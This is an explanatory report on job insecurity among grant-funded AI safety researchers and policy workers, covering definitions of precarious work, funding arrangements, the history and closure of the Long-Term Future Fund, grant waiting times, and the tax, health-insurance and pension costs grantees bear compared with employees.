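# Job insecurity among grant-funded workers in AI safety research and policy

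## What counts as insecure work in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research and work on policy and governance. The field is small, and philanthropy pays for a large part of it. Its biggest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Some of the money goes to universities and nonprofits that employ staff, and some goes directly to individuals, who receive a grant or stipend for a set period and often have no employer. Many of the nonprofits also depend on grants, so their permanent staff can lose their jobs when a funder does not renew a grant.

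People in the field often claim that job insecurity drives capable workers out, pushes them towards frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and makes them avoid risky research. Testing any of these claims requires a way to tell whose job is insecure. Pay and contract wording are not enough to settle this, because some short engagements in AI safety pay at a rate of half a million dollars a year, and an open-ended contract may have six months of funding behind it.

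### Four parts of precarity

Social scientists usually call insecure work *precarious*. In the sense used here, work is precarious when the worker cannot count on its continuation, its income or its legal basis, and when losing it would cost the worker a lot. How precarious it is depends on four things:

- how likely the work is to end;
- how much notice the worker gets;
- what protection comes with it, such as sick pay, health insurance, a pension or rights against dismissal;
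- how costly the loss would be, given the worker's savings, dependants, immigration status and next best position.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, measures something close to this. In its framework for job quality, as OECD's *How Good Is Your Job?* explains, "labour market security" covers the probability of losing a job and the economic cost of the loss. The probability side combines the risk of becoming unemployed with the expected length of unemployment. The cost side takes in how many workers public unemployment insurance covers and how generous it is. Earnings form a separate dimension, and so does the working environment. The result is an expected loss as a share of previous earnings, which for one worker comes to roughly:

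expected loss = chance of losing the work × length of the gap in years × share of pay that insurance does not replace

Two people on the same salary can have very different expected losses from job insecurity. In an invented example, an employee has a 5% chance of losing the job in a given year, would need four months to find another, and has insurance that would replace half the lost pay. The expected loss is 0.05 × 4/12 × 0.5, or less than 1% of a year's pay. Someone on a one-year grant has a 40% chance of being refused further funding when it ends, would also need four months to find work, and has no insurance. The expected loss is 0.4 × 4/12 × 1, or about 13%.

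The formula leaves out how much notice the grantee gets, which affects the result. A grantee who learns of the refusal four months before the money stops can search while still being paid, and the gap may disappear. The formula also leaves out losses other than earnings, such as losing the right to stay in a country.

### Low pay, self-employment and at-will jobs

Other researchers use different definitions. Kreshpaj, Orellana and colleagues (2020), in *What is precarious employment?*, reviewed existing definitions and concluded that the lack of a common one severely hampers comparison between studies. One influential definition has three dimensions: insecure employment, inadequate income, and a lack of rights and protection. *Trends in Precarious Employment in Sweden 1992–2017* measures those dimensions with five items, adds them into a score between −9 and 2, and classes workers who score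 below −3 as precarious. *Assessing the performance of a novel Finnish register-based measure of precarious employment* similarly counts temporary work as precarious only when it comes with other bad features, such as low income.

A measure of that kind suits AI safety less well than public health, where researchers study disadvantages that pile up on the same people. High pay could keep an AI safety researcher on a six-month grant from being counted as insecure, however doubtful their next grant. If low pay is part of the definition, a study also cannot separate workers who left for more money from those who left for a more secure job.

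*Relationship between Precarious Employment and Unmet Dental Care Needs among Korean Workers* distinguishes insecure work from low pay by classifying workers on both job stability and income, with the low-income line at two thirds of the median. One of the resulting groups has insecure jobs but adequate incomes, and it includes freelance professionals, couriers and temporary construction workers. Many AI safety grantees would belong in that group. Pay still matters to them, because well-paid people can save, and savings make a funding gap easier to get through.

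Self-employment raises a different problem, since some people want it. The Swedish researchers tracked the self-employed separately because the available data included little about the quality of their work. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Precarity and Its Associated Outcomes* treats precarity as including workers' own perceptions as well as the terms of their contracts. Perceptions probably affect who quits, but preferring independence doesn't change the odds that a funder will renew a grant. Choice does affect how much harm losing a grant causes, because people who choose to work alone when they could have had a good job can often go back to one.

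Most private-sector workers in the United States are employed at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at almost any time and for almost any reason. This gives them little formal protection and may look less secure than a two-year contract, but the job continues by default. Grant funding runs out unless the funder approves a renewal (a new grant that continues work already funded), which normally requires a fresh application.

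### Who pays whom

AI safety workers earn their income through seven main kinds of arrangement. The table shows the usual terms of each, though individual contracts can be better or worse.

| Arrangement | Likelihood of ending | Notice | Protection | Cost of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual grant, from a funder to a person | High: stops on a set date unless renewed | End date known; the decision on renewal may come late | Little or none | High without savings or a job to return to |
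| Fellowship stipend, from a lab or nonprofit | Near certain: the programme has an end date | Full notice of the end, none of what follows | Varies by programme and country | Depends on finding a post straight afterwards |
| Fixed-term post at a small nonprofit | High at the end of the term | End date known | Employee benefits | Lower where the employer helps with the next move |
| Open-ended post at a grant-funded nonprofit | Follows the organization's next grant | Formal notice period; real warning depends on candour about finances | Employee benefits while the organization lasts | Often high, as colleagues look for work at the same time |
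| University post on grant money | High at the end of the grant | End date known | University benefits for employees, fewer for stipend holders | Depends on academic vacancies |
| Policy placement or government term appointment | High at the end of the term | End date known | Strong for civil servants, weaker for outside fellows | Low for people with a post to return to |
| Job at a frontier lab | Lower: no end date | Little legal notice in the United States | Employee benefits | Usually low, higher where a visa depends on the job |

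An individual grant is the most basic of these arrangements. The funder pays a person for a stated period, usually without an employment contract. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose closure became public in 2026, supported many people this way.

Fellowships pay people as part of a structured programme. Anthropic advertised places for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, with a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States and benefits that vary by country. That would be about $200,000 over a full year, though a fellow cannot assume a full year. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have gone through the programme since early 2025. A later offer, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, plus other benefits, and is open only to applicants who already have the right to work in the United States. In all these cases, fellows know when their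 pay will end but have no promise of income after that.

Fixed-term employment can provide nearly everything a grant leaves out. In August 2026 MATS, a nonprofit whose mentored fellowship is a main route into the field, announced a Residency for experienced researchers lasting 6 to 24 months. Residents receive $155,000 to $285,000, medical insurance, a retirement plan, paid leave and visa support as needed, followed by four to eight weeks of "transition support". This transition support directly affects how much a Resident loses when the job ends, and few short contracts include anything like it. The programme takes at most 30 Residents a year. According to MATS's *How it works*, staff continually assess each project to decide what kind of support it needs next.

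Universities have used this model for much longer. OECD's *Reducing the precarity of academic research careers* uses the term "research precariat" for postdoctoral researchers in fixed-term positions with no prospect of permanent or continuous employment. According to Ei-iE's *OECD Study* (2021), a summary by the international federation of teachers' unions, most postdocs in the OECD study held short-term contracts or had no employment relationship. The finding covers science in general, so it applies to AI safety researchers in university groups only to the extent that their posts resemble those of other postdocs, as they appear to.

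Government work can be both temporary and well protected. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, advertised a post of 12 to 24 months at £85,000 to £135,000, with an average employer pension contribution of 27%. A recruit could take it as a temporary appointment, a loan or a secondment. That choice matters more to the recruit's security than the length of the post, because a civil servant on loan or an employee on secondment normally has a job to go back to, while someone who resigned from a nonprofit to take the temporary appointment does not.

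The pension is valuable. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's 2026 *Cyber Security Researcher* advert, for a post at the same institute, lists an employer contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, or about 29%. Existing civil servants at risk of redundancy can also use a redeployment interview scheme if they meet a vacancy's minimum requirements, according to the AI Security Institute's 2025 *Research Scientist* advert.

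In policy placement fellowships, a nonprofit pays the fellow, who works in a legislator's office, an agency or a think tank. The supervisor there may be very pleased with the fellow's work but have no budget to keep them on.

### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The comparable figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.

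McAleese searched for organizations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an automated research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The technical list has 70 organizations, 67 of which were active in 2025, with 604 full-time-equivalent staff. The summary gives 49 non-technical organizations with 500 staff, but the published table lists 45 with 489. Technical staff numbers had grown by about 21% a year and non-technical numbers by about 30%. Extrapolating those rates gives about 730 technical and 650 non-technical staff in 2026, although McAleese's earlier model underestimated the 2025 technical figure by about a fifth.

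The technical table shows roughly how the arrangements divide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for 85 of the 604, university groups for about 130, and the UK AI Security Institute for 50. The remaining 340 or so, more than half, are mostly at nonprofits and startups, many with fewer than ten people. On the non-technical side, the European AI Office, the UK institute and its US counterpart together have 85. The tables don't cover contract types or funding reserves, so they can't be used to calculate what share of these jobs are insecure.

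These counts also miss independent researchers, because a search that starts from organizations will not find someone working at home on an individual grant. Only two rows in the technical table consist of one named person counted as a single full-time equivalent. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group, objected that the analysis really measured the number of people working at AI safety organizations, and McAleese agreed. The commenter also put the group's size at about 18, while McAleese had put it at 10. Some errors inflate the count instead. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did work relevant to the risks of transformative AI. On balance an undercount seems more likely, and it would leave out independent researchers, who are among the least secure workers in the field.

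The number of people living on individual grants at any one time remains a guess, even with figures from training programmes. MATS reports that it has supported more than 630 researchers, but that is a running total over several years. Many of them have since taken jobs at organizations in McAleese's tables, some may have left the field, and others may have gone on to an Anthropic fellowship and so be counted by both programmes.

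### Hard cases

John Wentworth is an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). His 2021 essay, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, describes self-employment "and everything that goes with it", funded in part by several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Though this arrangement resembles insecure work, Wentworth, then 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and chose his own research agenda. He was plainly happy and recommended the life to others.

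In 2021, Wentworth's grants could end, and he had no employer to support him if they did. But each application took him about a day and decisions came back in about a month, so he would have learned of a refusal quickly. He also reported that the main funder did not have enough good projects to spend its money on. He had worked as a data scientist until late 2018 and could return to that well-paid occupation. He had already gone about a year between quitting that job and winning his first grant, and had spent part of that time trying other things. The chance of losing the work was moderate and the loss would have been bearable, so by the definition above he had insecure income but was not in a precarious position, or only mildly so.

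That verdict applies to one person's circumstances in one year. The same grant would be precarious for someone with two children, no savings and no profession outside the field. The funder's situation matters as much. Wentworth wrote when funders were looking for researchers to support, and the fund he recommended has since announced its closure. The arrangement also worked for him, and people who lived on savings for a year and never got a grant had less reason to write a guide to it.

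The Anthropic Residency is a test case for whether well-paid temporary work counts as insecure. Anthropic took applications until November 22, 2026 for placements of six weeks, three months or six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. At that rate, a six-week placement pays between $40,000 and $58,000, and a six-month placement between $175,000 and $250,000. The places are for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders, senior engineers and others who have led ambitious technical work and want to move into AI safety full-time. Anthropic aims for every Resident to be in a position to continue in AI research, at the company or elsewhere, but this is not an offer of a further job.

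A six-month placement is hardly precarious for a tenured professor on leave, who has known the end date from the start and has a post to return to. An engineer who resigns to take the placement is more exposed, and may also have to move, since most full-time research roles at Anthropic require relocation to San Francisco. Even so, savings from six months of the placement's high pay could fund a long job search. Those savings would soften the loss of the job, but the work would still be temporary.

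A much lower-paid contract can last longer. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year research post, outside AI safety, at £45,505 to £51,465 with benefits. Its holder would earn far less per month than a Resident but could sign a one-year lease without worrying that the contract would end first.

The last case is a hypothetical researcher with an open-ended contract at a nonprofit that has six months of money left. A survey that asked only about contract type would class this person as secure, a mistake that researchers on precarity have warned about for years. *Precarious Employment and Stress* points out that precarity affects permanent as well as temporary workers, so contract type cannot be the only indicator. This researcher's job will last only as long as the nonprofit's money. The formal notice period may be a month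 or two, and whether staff get useful warning depends on whether the director tells them how much is in the bank. If the organization closes, all its staff start applying for the same few vacancies at once. A colleague elsewhere on a two-year fixed-term contract, with the whole salary already set aside, has a safer job despite the weaker contract.

Grant-funded organizations rarely hold many years of money, so a fixed cut-off for reserves, such as six months, could classify nearly everyone at a nonprofit as precarious. A better measure is how likely the organization is to have money after its current reserves run out. A nonprofit with six months of money and a funder that has renewed its grant four times is in a different position from one with the same reserves whose only funder has just announced a change of strategy. A worker deciding whether to start looking for another job would need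 to know about the funder.

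## Living from one grant to the next

People who live on individual grants apply for one after another, often while the current one is still running. If a decision comes late or an application is rejected, they go without pay.

LTFF left the fullest public record of this cycle. Between 2017 and its closure in 2026, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

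### Applying, working and applying again

A hypothetical researcher quits a software job to study how humans can monitor AI systems, and in 2022 asks LTFF for $80,000 to cover a year. Writing the application takes a day or two. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of the fund's applicants heard back within 29 days, according to the fund's report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% of those that passed a quick first screening.

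In those sixteen months LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. The median AI safety grant in 2022 was smaller, at about $19,000, which would pay the invented researcher for less than three months. Some small grants covered travel or topped up another income, so a small grant did not always cover a short period. At the high end, the fund approved a year-long stipend of $220,000 for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher who had already received about $30,000 from it in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Fund managers often set stipends at 30% below what the person could earn in industry.

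A researcher on a one-year grant has less than a year to produce results before applying for the next one. If the funder takes two months to decide and another month to pay, the researcher must apply after nine months to avoid a gap in funding. On a six-month grant, the researcher would have to apply after three months, probably with very little to show.

The person who approved a worker's first grant may have left the funder by the time the worker applies for renewal. At LTFF, most applications were each evaluated by one manager, and the chair then checked the decision. Asya Bergal chaired the fund until 2023, and her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* lists several permanent managers who joined and left during that time, as well as several guest managers. JJ Hepburn, who ran the support organization AI Safety Support, knew someone whose funder paid for a year's work and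 then refused a second year. Hepburn compares this to being fired without severance pay by a manager one has never met.

Coefficient Giving runs a separate programme for people moving into the field. Its career transition grants pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and time to explore options. They are one-off by default, and apart from those for PhDs, most last less than a year. When the programme's staff use it to fund independent research, they sometimes tell the grantee that renewal is unlikely. One staff member has guessed that most recipients find a paid position in under a year, but this isn't based on a follow-up study. A grantee who knows there will be no second grant can at least start looking for a job straight away, when they might otherwise have waited until a renewal was refused.

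### How the odds add up

Suppose that a researcher has a one-year grant and that each yearly renewal succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of winning three renewals in a row is *p* × *p* × *p*, or *p*³. The researcher is certain of the first year, has a chance *p* of a second, *p*² of a third, and so on, so the expected length of the funded spell is:

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*) years

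| Chance of each renewal | Chance of three in a row | Expected funded spell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 2 years |
| 0.7 | 34% | 3.3 years |
| 0.9 | 73% | 10 years |

All three values of *p* are assumptions, because LTFF's published acceptance rates do not separate renewals from first requests. If renewals were no easier to get than other grants, *p* would be 0.374 and about 5% of researchers would win three in a row. The true figure is probably higher, since people seeking renewal have already convinced the funder and have work to show.

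A few long careers raise the average time researchers stay funded. At *p* = 0.7 the average is 3.3 years, but 30% of researchers lose their funding after the first year and 51% have lost it by the end of the second.

Differences in researchers' chances of renewal matter too. Suppose half of new grantees have a 90% chance at each renewal and the other half have 50%, so the average is still 70%. The chance that a randomly chosen new grantee wins three renewals rises from 34% to 43%, and the expected spell rises from 3.3 years to six. But six is the average of ten years for the first group and two for the second, and a new grantee may not know which group they are in.

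Waiting for a funder's decision costs a researcher money even when the application succeeds. If the researcher on $80,000 a year applies only when the grant ends, and then waits three months without pay, each $80,000 has to last fifteen months, which cuts yearly income by 20%, to $64,000. With six-month grants of $40,000 and the same wait, each grant has to last nine months, and yearly income falls by a third, to about $53,000. Applying early avoids the gap only if the funder decides before the current grant ends.

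### The collapse of FTX

A funder's troubles affect all its grantees at once, although the arithmetic so far has treated each renewal as a separate event. The largest shock of this kind came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founders financed the FTX Future Fund, which had begun making grants earlier that year and had quickly become a large funder of AI safety. The fund spread its money widely, and the prospect of further grants encouraged new people and projects to enter the field.

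Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, and others were afraid to spend what they had received. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can sometimes recover, or "claw back", payments it made before it failed and share them among its creditors. A researcher who had already spent a grant on rent would have to find other money to repay it if it were clawed back. Other funders replaced only some of the lost grants.

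The fear had some basis, at least for organizations. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone had organized a round of funding called Lightspeed Grants, and Hepburn asked publicly why there had been no second round. Habryka replied that a main reason was a shortage of operating money, and added that handing out millions of dollars did not combine well with being sued by FTX.

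People who had never taken money from FTX were also affected. LTFF raised its standard for funding at the end of 2022, and its managers calculated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. If the chance of renewal fell by the same proportion, a researcher's 70% chance would have dropped to about 50%, and their expected time on funding would have fallen from 3.3 years to two, with no change in the quality of their work.

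Competition was growing at the same time. LTFF received 211 applications in 2020. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263 of them.

### The hold of 2023 and the end of AI Safety Support

By July 2023 LTFF had about $993,000 in reserve, enough for roughly one month at that spring's rate of spending. Coefficient Giving had supplied about 45% of LTFF's money in 2022, and LTFF was trying to become less dependent on it. The managers were unsure how much they could raise, so they put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the applications that were good enough to fund.

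Some applicants did not know about the hold and thought the delay was ordinary. One who had applied at the end of April wrote to the fund twice over the next four months and got no reply until a manager apologized on a public forum for missing the emails. If the fund had refused these applicants, they would have known to try other funders or look for a job, and an honest "yes, if we can raise the money" would have let them judge the odds.

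AI Safety Support was waiting for a funding decision from LTFF at about this time. It offered newcomers coaching, a newsletter and advice, and was particularly useful to people with no connections in the field. It ran out of money before the fund reached a decision, and Hepburn announced an indefinite pause. The Australian charity of the same name continued to support several other projects.

A commenter on the announcement attributed the closure entirely to lack of funding, but Hepburn attributed it to both lack of funding and burnout. By the time the money ran out, Hepburn had decided that even a successful application would only have paid for a last stretch of work, because Hepburn was not willing to apply again after that.

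A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that LTFF had delayed its decision because it was short of money. The fund would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the normal standard. Hepburn had also been talking to a donor who could have paid for a whole year of AI Safety Support, but the donor had hesitated because LTFF had not decided, and assumed that its managers had found a problem with the project. If Hepburn had known the real reason for the delay, the donor might have stepped in. Hepburn might have stopped anyway, but an email explaining the delay would have taken the fund little effort.

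### Late answers and slow answers

Hepburn, who lost a lot of sleep guessing when the answer would come, concluded from the experience that an overdue decision does more harm than a slow one. In Hepburn's example, an applicant who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it after 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 days and gets it after 85. The second applicant can plan around the date, for example by taking temporary work. Once the promised date has passed, the first has to guess whether the answer will come tomorrow or in two months, and whether another email will annoy the person who decides on their income.

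Hepburn thinks publishing average response times doesn't solve the problem, because applicants still have no date after which their application counts as late. Hepburn compares this to a taxi app that shows passengers the average wait over the past year but not where their driver is.

The argument works best for people who still have an income while they wait. Someone without savings may well prefer the answer after 35 days, even if it is late, because the extra 50 days amount to about $11,000 in pay at $80,000 a year. Hepburn's evidence is also limited to personal experience and the stories of people who got in touch after AI Safety Support closed, some of whom had stopped applying. Those stories show that late decisions can do serious harm, but not how often they do.

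By LTFF's own figures, some applicants wait far longer than most for a decision. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the median wait at about one month and the average at about two, and called this "obviously very bad". The average is double the median because some waits are very long. If nine applicants hear after 30 days and a tenth after 330, for instance, the median is 30 days and the average is 60.

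The fund was still promising on its website to answer within eight weeks. A critic in the same discussion complained that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the eight weeks had passed to learn the status of their applications. Others defended the fund by comparing it with the rest of philanthropy. One experienced fundraiser guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders, and that three to six months was typical. Both sides could be right, since the critic was objecting to broken promises and the defenders were defending the total time, though by Hepburn's argument the broken promises matter more.

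Zhang and the other managers gave several reasons for the delays. LTFF was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Habryka, one of the managers, said the volume had grown about fivefold in one to two years. The shortage of money slowed decisions further, because managers held on to good applications while they raised funds or tried to pass the applications to other funders. They also deliberated longer over borderline cases because they had less to spend.

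Fixed rounds, with one deadline for applicants and another for the funder, would have told every applicant when to expect a decision. Habryka objected that some of LTFF's most valuable grants needed an answer very quickly. He also said that applications differed greatly in how long they took to assess, so in a fixed round the quick ones would have to wait for the slow ones.

### Why funders find some grants legally awkward

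A charity has to spend its money on charitable purposes. When it funds another charity, it can rely partly on that organization's own legal duties and accounts. An individual has no such duties, so the funder must confirm that the project is charitable and keep records to prove it. American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support candidates for office, so a funder also needs to know in advance how close a policy project will come to either.

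These checks can take more time than a small grant seems to justify. LTFF belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes the effective altruism movement. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that most of its grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but many of those Parikh found most exciting did not. They went to individuals or for-profit companies, or paid for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate share of time and created disproportionate risk for CEA, so Parikh came to limit what the fund would consider.

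Policy workers had suspected something similar for years. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, a critique written from an applicant's perspective, reports that the fund's staff had admitted to applying a higher bar to policy work. The writer calls the evidence circumstantial and acknowledges that the fund may have received few good policy proposals or thought some of them harmful. Legal caution could explain part of a higher bar, but so could doubts about the projects.

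One way round the problem is a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages grants for a project with no legal entity of its own. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in July 2026, uses this method. According to its *Apply for funding*, staff determine whether an individual's work qualifies as charitable and provide fiscal sponsorship if it does. Work that doesn't qualify can still receive money, but only from funders on the platform who can make non-charitable grants. A researcher writing advocacy material may therefore have fewer possible funders than one running experiments, even if their work is equally good.

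### The closure of LTFF and its successors

LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, with about $3.7 million remaining. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that the legal friction had made them less enthusiastic. The fund was also less necessary than it had been in 2017, because other funders now made many grants for technical research, career transitions and policy.

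The managers kept control of about three quarters of the remaining money, to distribute among existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds, the part of CEA that had housed LTFF. Applicants who had agreed to let LTFF share their applications did not need to resubmit them to Lightcone Commons. The managers promised to answer all outstanding applications.

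The closure was therefore orderly, and much better explained than the 2023 hold. But anyone living on an LTFF grant lost the funder that had already judged their work worth funding. The new fund accepts applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000, which would cover a year for many researchers, but it describes the grants as early-stage funding to start new projects. Someone in the third year of the same research may fit that description less easily than someone just starting.

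Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) forecast that the program's first round would distribute $15 million to $25 million from several donors, with further rounds about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors decide which evaluators to follow and how closely. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one evaluator dislikes a grantee's renewal, the grantee can still get money through another. But donors can change their allocations or leave before the round ends, so a promising ranking doesn't guarantee a grant.

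### Waiting times in late 2026

Lightcone Commons accepted applications for its first round until August 22, 2026, promised recommendations by about October 22, and expected most grantees to have the money within a month after that. Anyone who applied later would hear around January 22, 2027, so missing the deadline by a day lengthened the expected wait for an answer from two months to five. If the platform keeps to this pattern and applications arrive evenly, the average wait will be about three and a half months.

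Someone whose LTFF grant ended on September 30 and who missed the August deadline might not have received new money until late February 2027, even if their next application succeeded. At $80,000 a year, that gap of nearly five months would cost them about $32,000.

By mid-November the platform had announced that the first round's grants were decided. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* puts the average processing time for charitable grant applications at more than six months, so a five-month wait would be quicker than average. However, the platform competes with the funders it is describing, and LTFF's median had been about a month. Habryka wants individual grantmakers with their own budgets to give most successful applicants at least part of their money within one to two weeks. The first round had few such grants, so it is not yet clear whether this can work at scale.

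The Transformative AI Fund has made answering applicants quickly and reliably one of its main priorities. It declined to publish a target at its launch because, it said, it did not want to give numbers before it could stand behind them. It warned that early applicants would wait longer while a new team settled in. Its first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026, is meant to include figures on the fund's performance.

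Other funders do commit to a timetable. Astralis Foundation told applicants to *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed on October 23, 2026, to expect a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. Most grants under the call were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, though, which is more than a single researcher usually needs.

Applicants who get a quick decision may still be rejected. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists, received more than 800 applications in its first round. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, at most 7.5% of those who applied. The applicants came from 466 institutions, so these odds are a poor guide to what an independent researcher would face, but they show that a field with much more money can still turn most people away.

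The new money could also disappear suddenly, as FTX's did. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier labs will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. Employees of these companies are becoming important donors, and Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's largest donors and both participants in Lightcone's first round, are also heavily exposed to AI. A crash could therefore shrink several funders' budgets at once, and a researcher who had applied to three of them would have little more protection than one who had applied to a single fund.

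## Insurance, pensions and leave when nobody is your employer

People living on grants must buy, or do without, most of what an employer provides on top of pay. Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked grantees whether $50,000 of grant money was better or worse than a $50,000 salary. Steven Byrnes, an independent alignment researcher in the United States, replied that grant income had been "considerably worse", even leaving aside the benefits that often come with a job.

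### What an employment contract carries

Most people whose main income is an individual grant count as self-employed. The table compares their position in 2026 with that of employees in the United States and Britain.

| | US employee | UK employee | Self-employed grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social insurance | Employer pays 7.65% of salary | Employer pays 15% of salary above £5,000 | US: pays both shares. UK: pays 6% on most profits |
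| Health cover | Usually through the employer | National Health Service | US: buys a plan. UK: National Health Service |
| Pension | Common, but federal law does not require it | Employer pays at least 3% of qualifying earnings | Own savings only |
| Sick pay | No general federal right; some states require it | At least £123.25 a week, or 80% of pay if lower, from the first day | None |
| Parental leave | 12 weeks unpaid at larger employers; some states pay | Up to 52 weeks of maternity leave, 39 of them paid | US: little or none. UK: Maternity Allowance |
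| Unemployment insurance | Yes | Yes, with enough contributions | Generally none |
| Notice and dismissal | Little protection | Statutory notice, and protection against unfair dismissal after two years (six months from January 2027) | Whatever the grant agreement provides |

American law requires employers to provide so few benefits that the gap between a grantee and an employee depends mostly on who the employer is. The federal right to 12 weeks of unpaid family leave applies only at private employers with 50 or more staff, and most AI safety nonprofits are smaller than that.

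A good employer can contribute a lot on top of salary. Sponsored Programs Foundation's *SPF Employer-Paid Benefit/Payroll Tax Rates* (2026) lists what a university research foundation in California adds to its staff's pay. Payroll taxes, unemployment insurance and smaller items come to 13.69% of salary, retirement adds another 10%, and the cheapest health plan costs $1,359.70 a month for a single employee. For a single employee earning $90,000, these contributions total about $37,600 a year. For an employee with a family, the same health plan alone costs nearly $49,000 a year.

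In Britain, a self-employed grantee earning £50,000 pays about £2,250 in National Insurance, the social insurance contribution, while an employee on the same salary pays about £3,000. The employer would also pay at least £1,300 into a pension and £6,750 in National Insurance, though an allowance cancels much or all of the National Insurance charge for small employers. A British grantee loses little through tax or health cover, but gets no employer pension contribution, no paid holiday (employees get 5.6 weeks) and no sick pay.

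### A $90,000 grant against a $90,000 salary

This example compares a one-year, $90,000 grant with a $90,000 job for a single 40-year-old American. The grantee has no project expenses. The employer pays the whole health premium and puts 3% of salary into a retirement account.

The first difference is tax. According to Social Security Administration's *2026 Update*, employee and employer each pay 6.2% for Social Security, on earnings up to $184,500, and 1.45% for Medicare. A self-employed person pays both shares, which makes 15.3%. IRS's *Topic no. 554, Self-employment tax* explains that this rate generally applies to 92.35% of net earnings, so the grantee owes:

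$90,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153 = $12,717

The employee pays $6,885. The grantee can deduct half of the self-employment tax when working out income tax, and the IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)* describes a similar deduction for health insurance premiums.

Self-employed Americans usually buy health insurance on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The benchmark plan for a 40-year-old costs an average of $625 a month in 2026, or $7,500 a year, according to *Average Monthly Marketplace Premiums by Metal Tier*, a table from the health policy research organization KFF.

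| | $90,000 salary | $90,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | −$6,885 | −$12,717 |
| Health insurance premium | Employer pays | −$7,500 |
| Retirement saving of $2,700 | Employer pays | −$2,700 |
| Left before income tax | $83,115 | $67,083 |

After federal income tax, the grant is worth about the same as a salary of $73,000 with these benefits. Some self-employed people can also deduct up to a fifth of their business income, which raises the equivalent salary to about $76,000. Byrnes found that the deduction helped, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. If the employer contributed 10% to retirement, as the Californian foundation does, the grant would match a salary of only $68,000 to $70,000. State taxes would change all these figures somewhat.

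The cost of leave is harder to estimate. A fixed grant pays the same whether or not its holder takes a holiday, so time off within the year reduces research time, and perhaps weakens a renewal application, but doesn't reduce income. If the funder expects 52 full weeks of work, four weeks of holiday and illness stretch the money over 56 weeks, and the equivalent salary falls to between $67,000 and $69,000. Three months off after a birth would lower it much further, unless the funder added money as well as time.

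The comparison also leaves out the quality of the health plan. A standard plan in the benchmark's tier has an average deductible of $5,304, which the patient pays before most coverage starts. Many employers offer better coverage.

### After the enhanced subsidies

The federal government capped what people with higher incomes paid for a benchmark plan at 8.5% of their income until the end of 2025, when Congress let the cap expire. According to KFF's *8 Things to Watch for the 2026 ACA Open Enrollment Period*, a single person with an income above $62,600 gets no federal help with premiums in 2026. The $90,000 grantee is over that limit, although a large contribution to a tax-deductible retirement account could bring their countable income below it.

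The cap would have held this 40-year-old's 2026 premium to about $6,300 instead of $7,500, a modest difference. A 60-year-old pays roughly twice the premium for the same plan and so loses more than $9,000 a year without the cap. Premiums also vary by state. The average benchmark premium at age 40 is $570 a month in California, $817 in New York and $1,073 in West Virginia.

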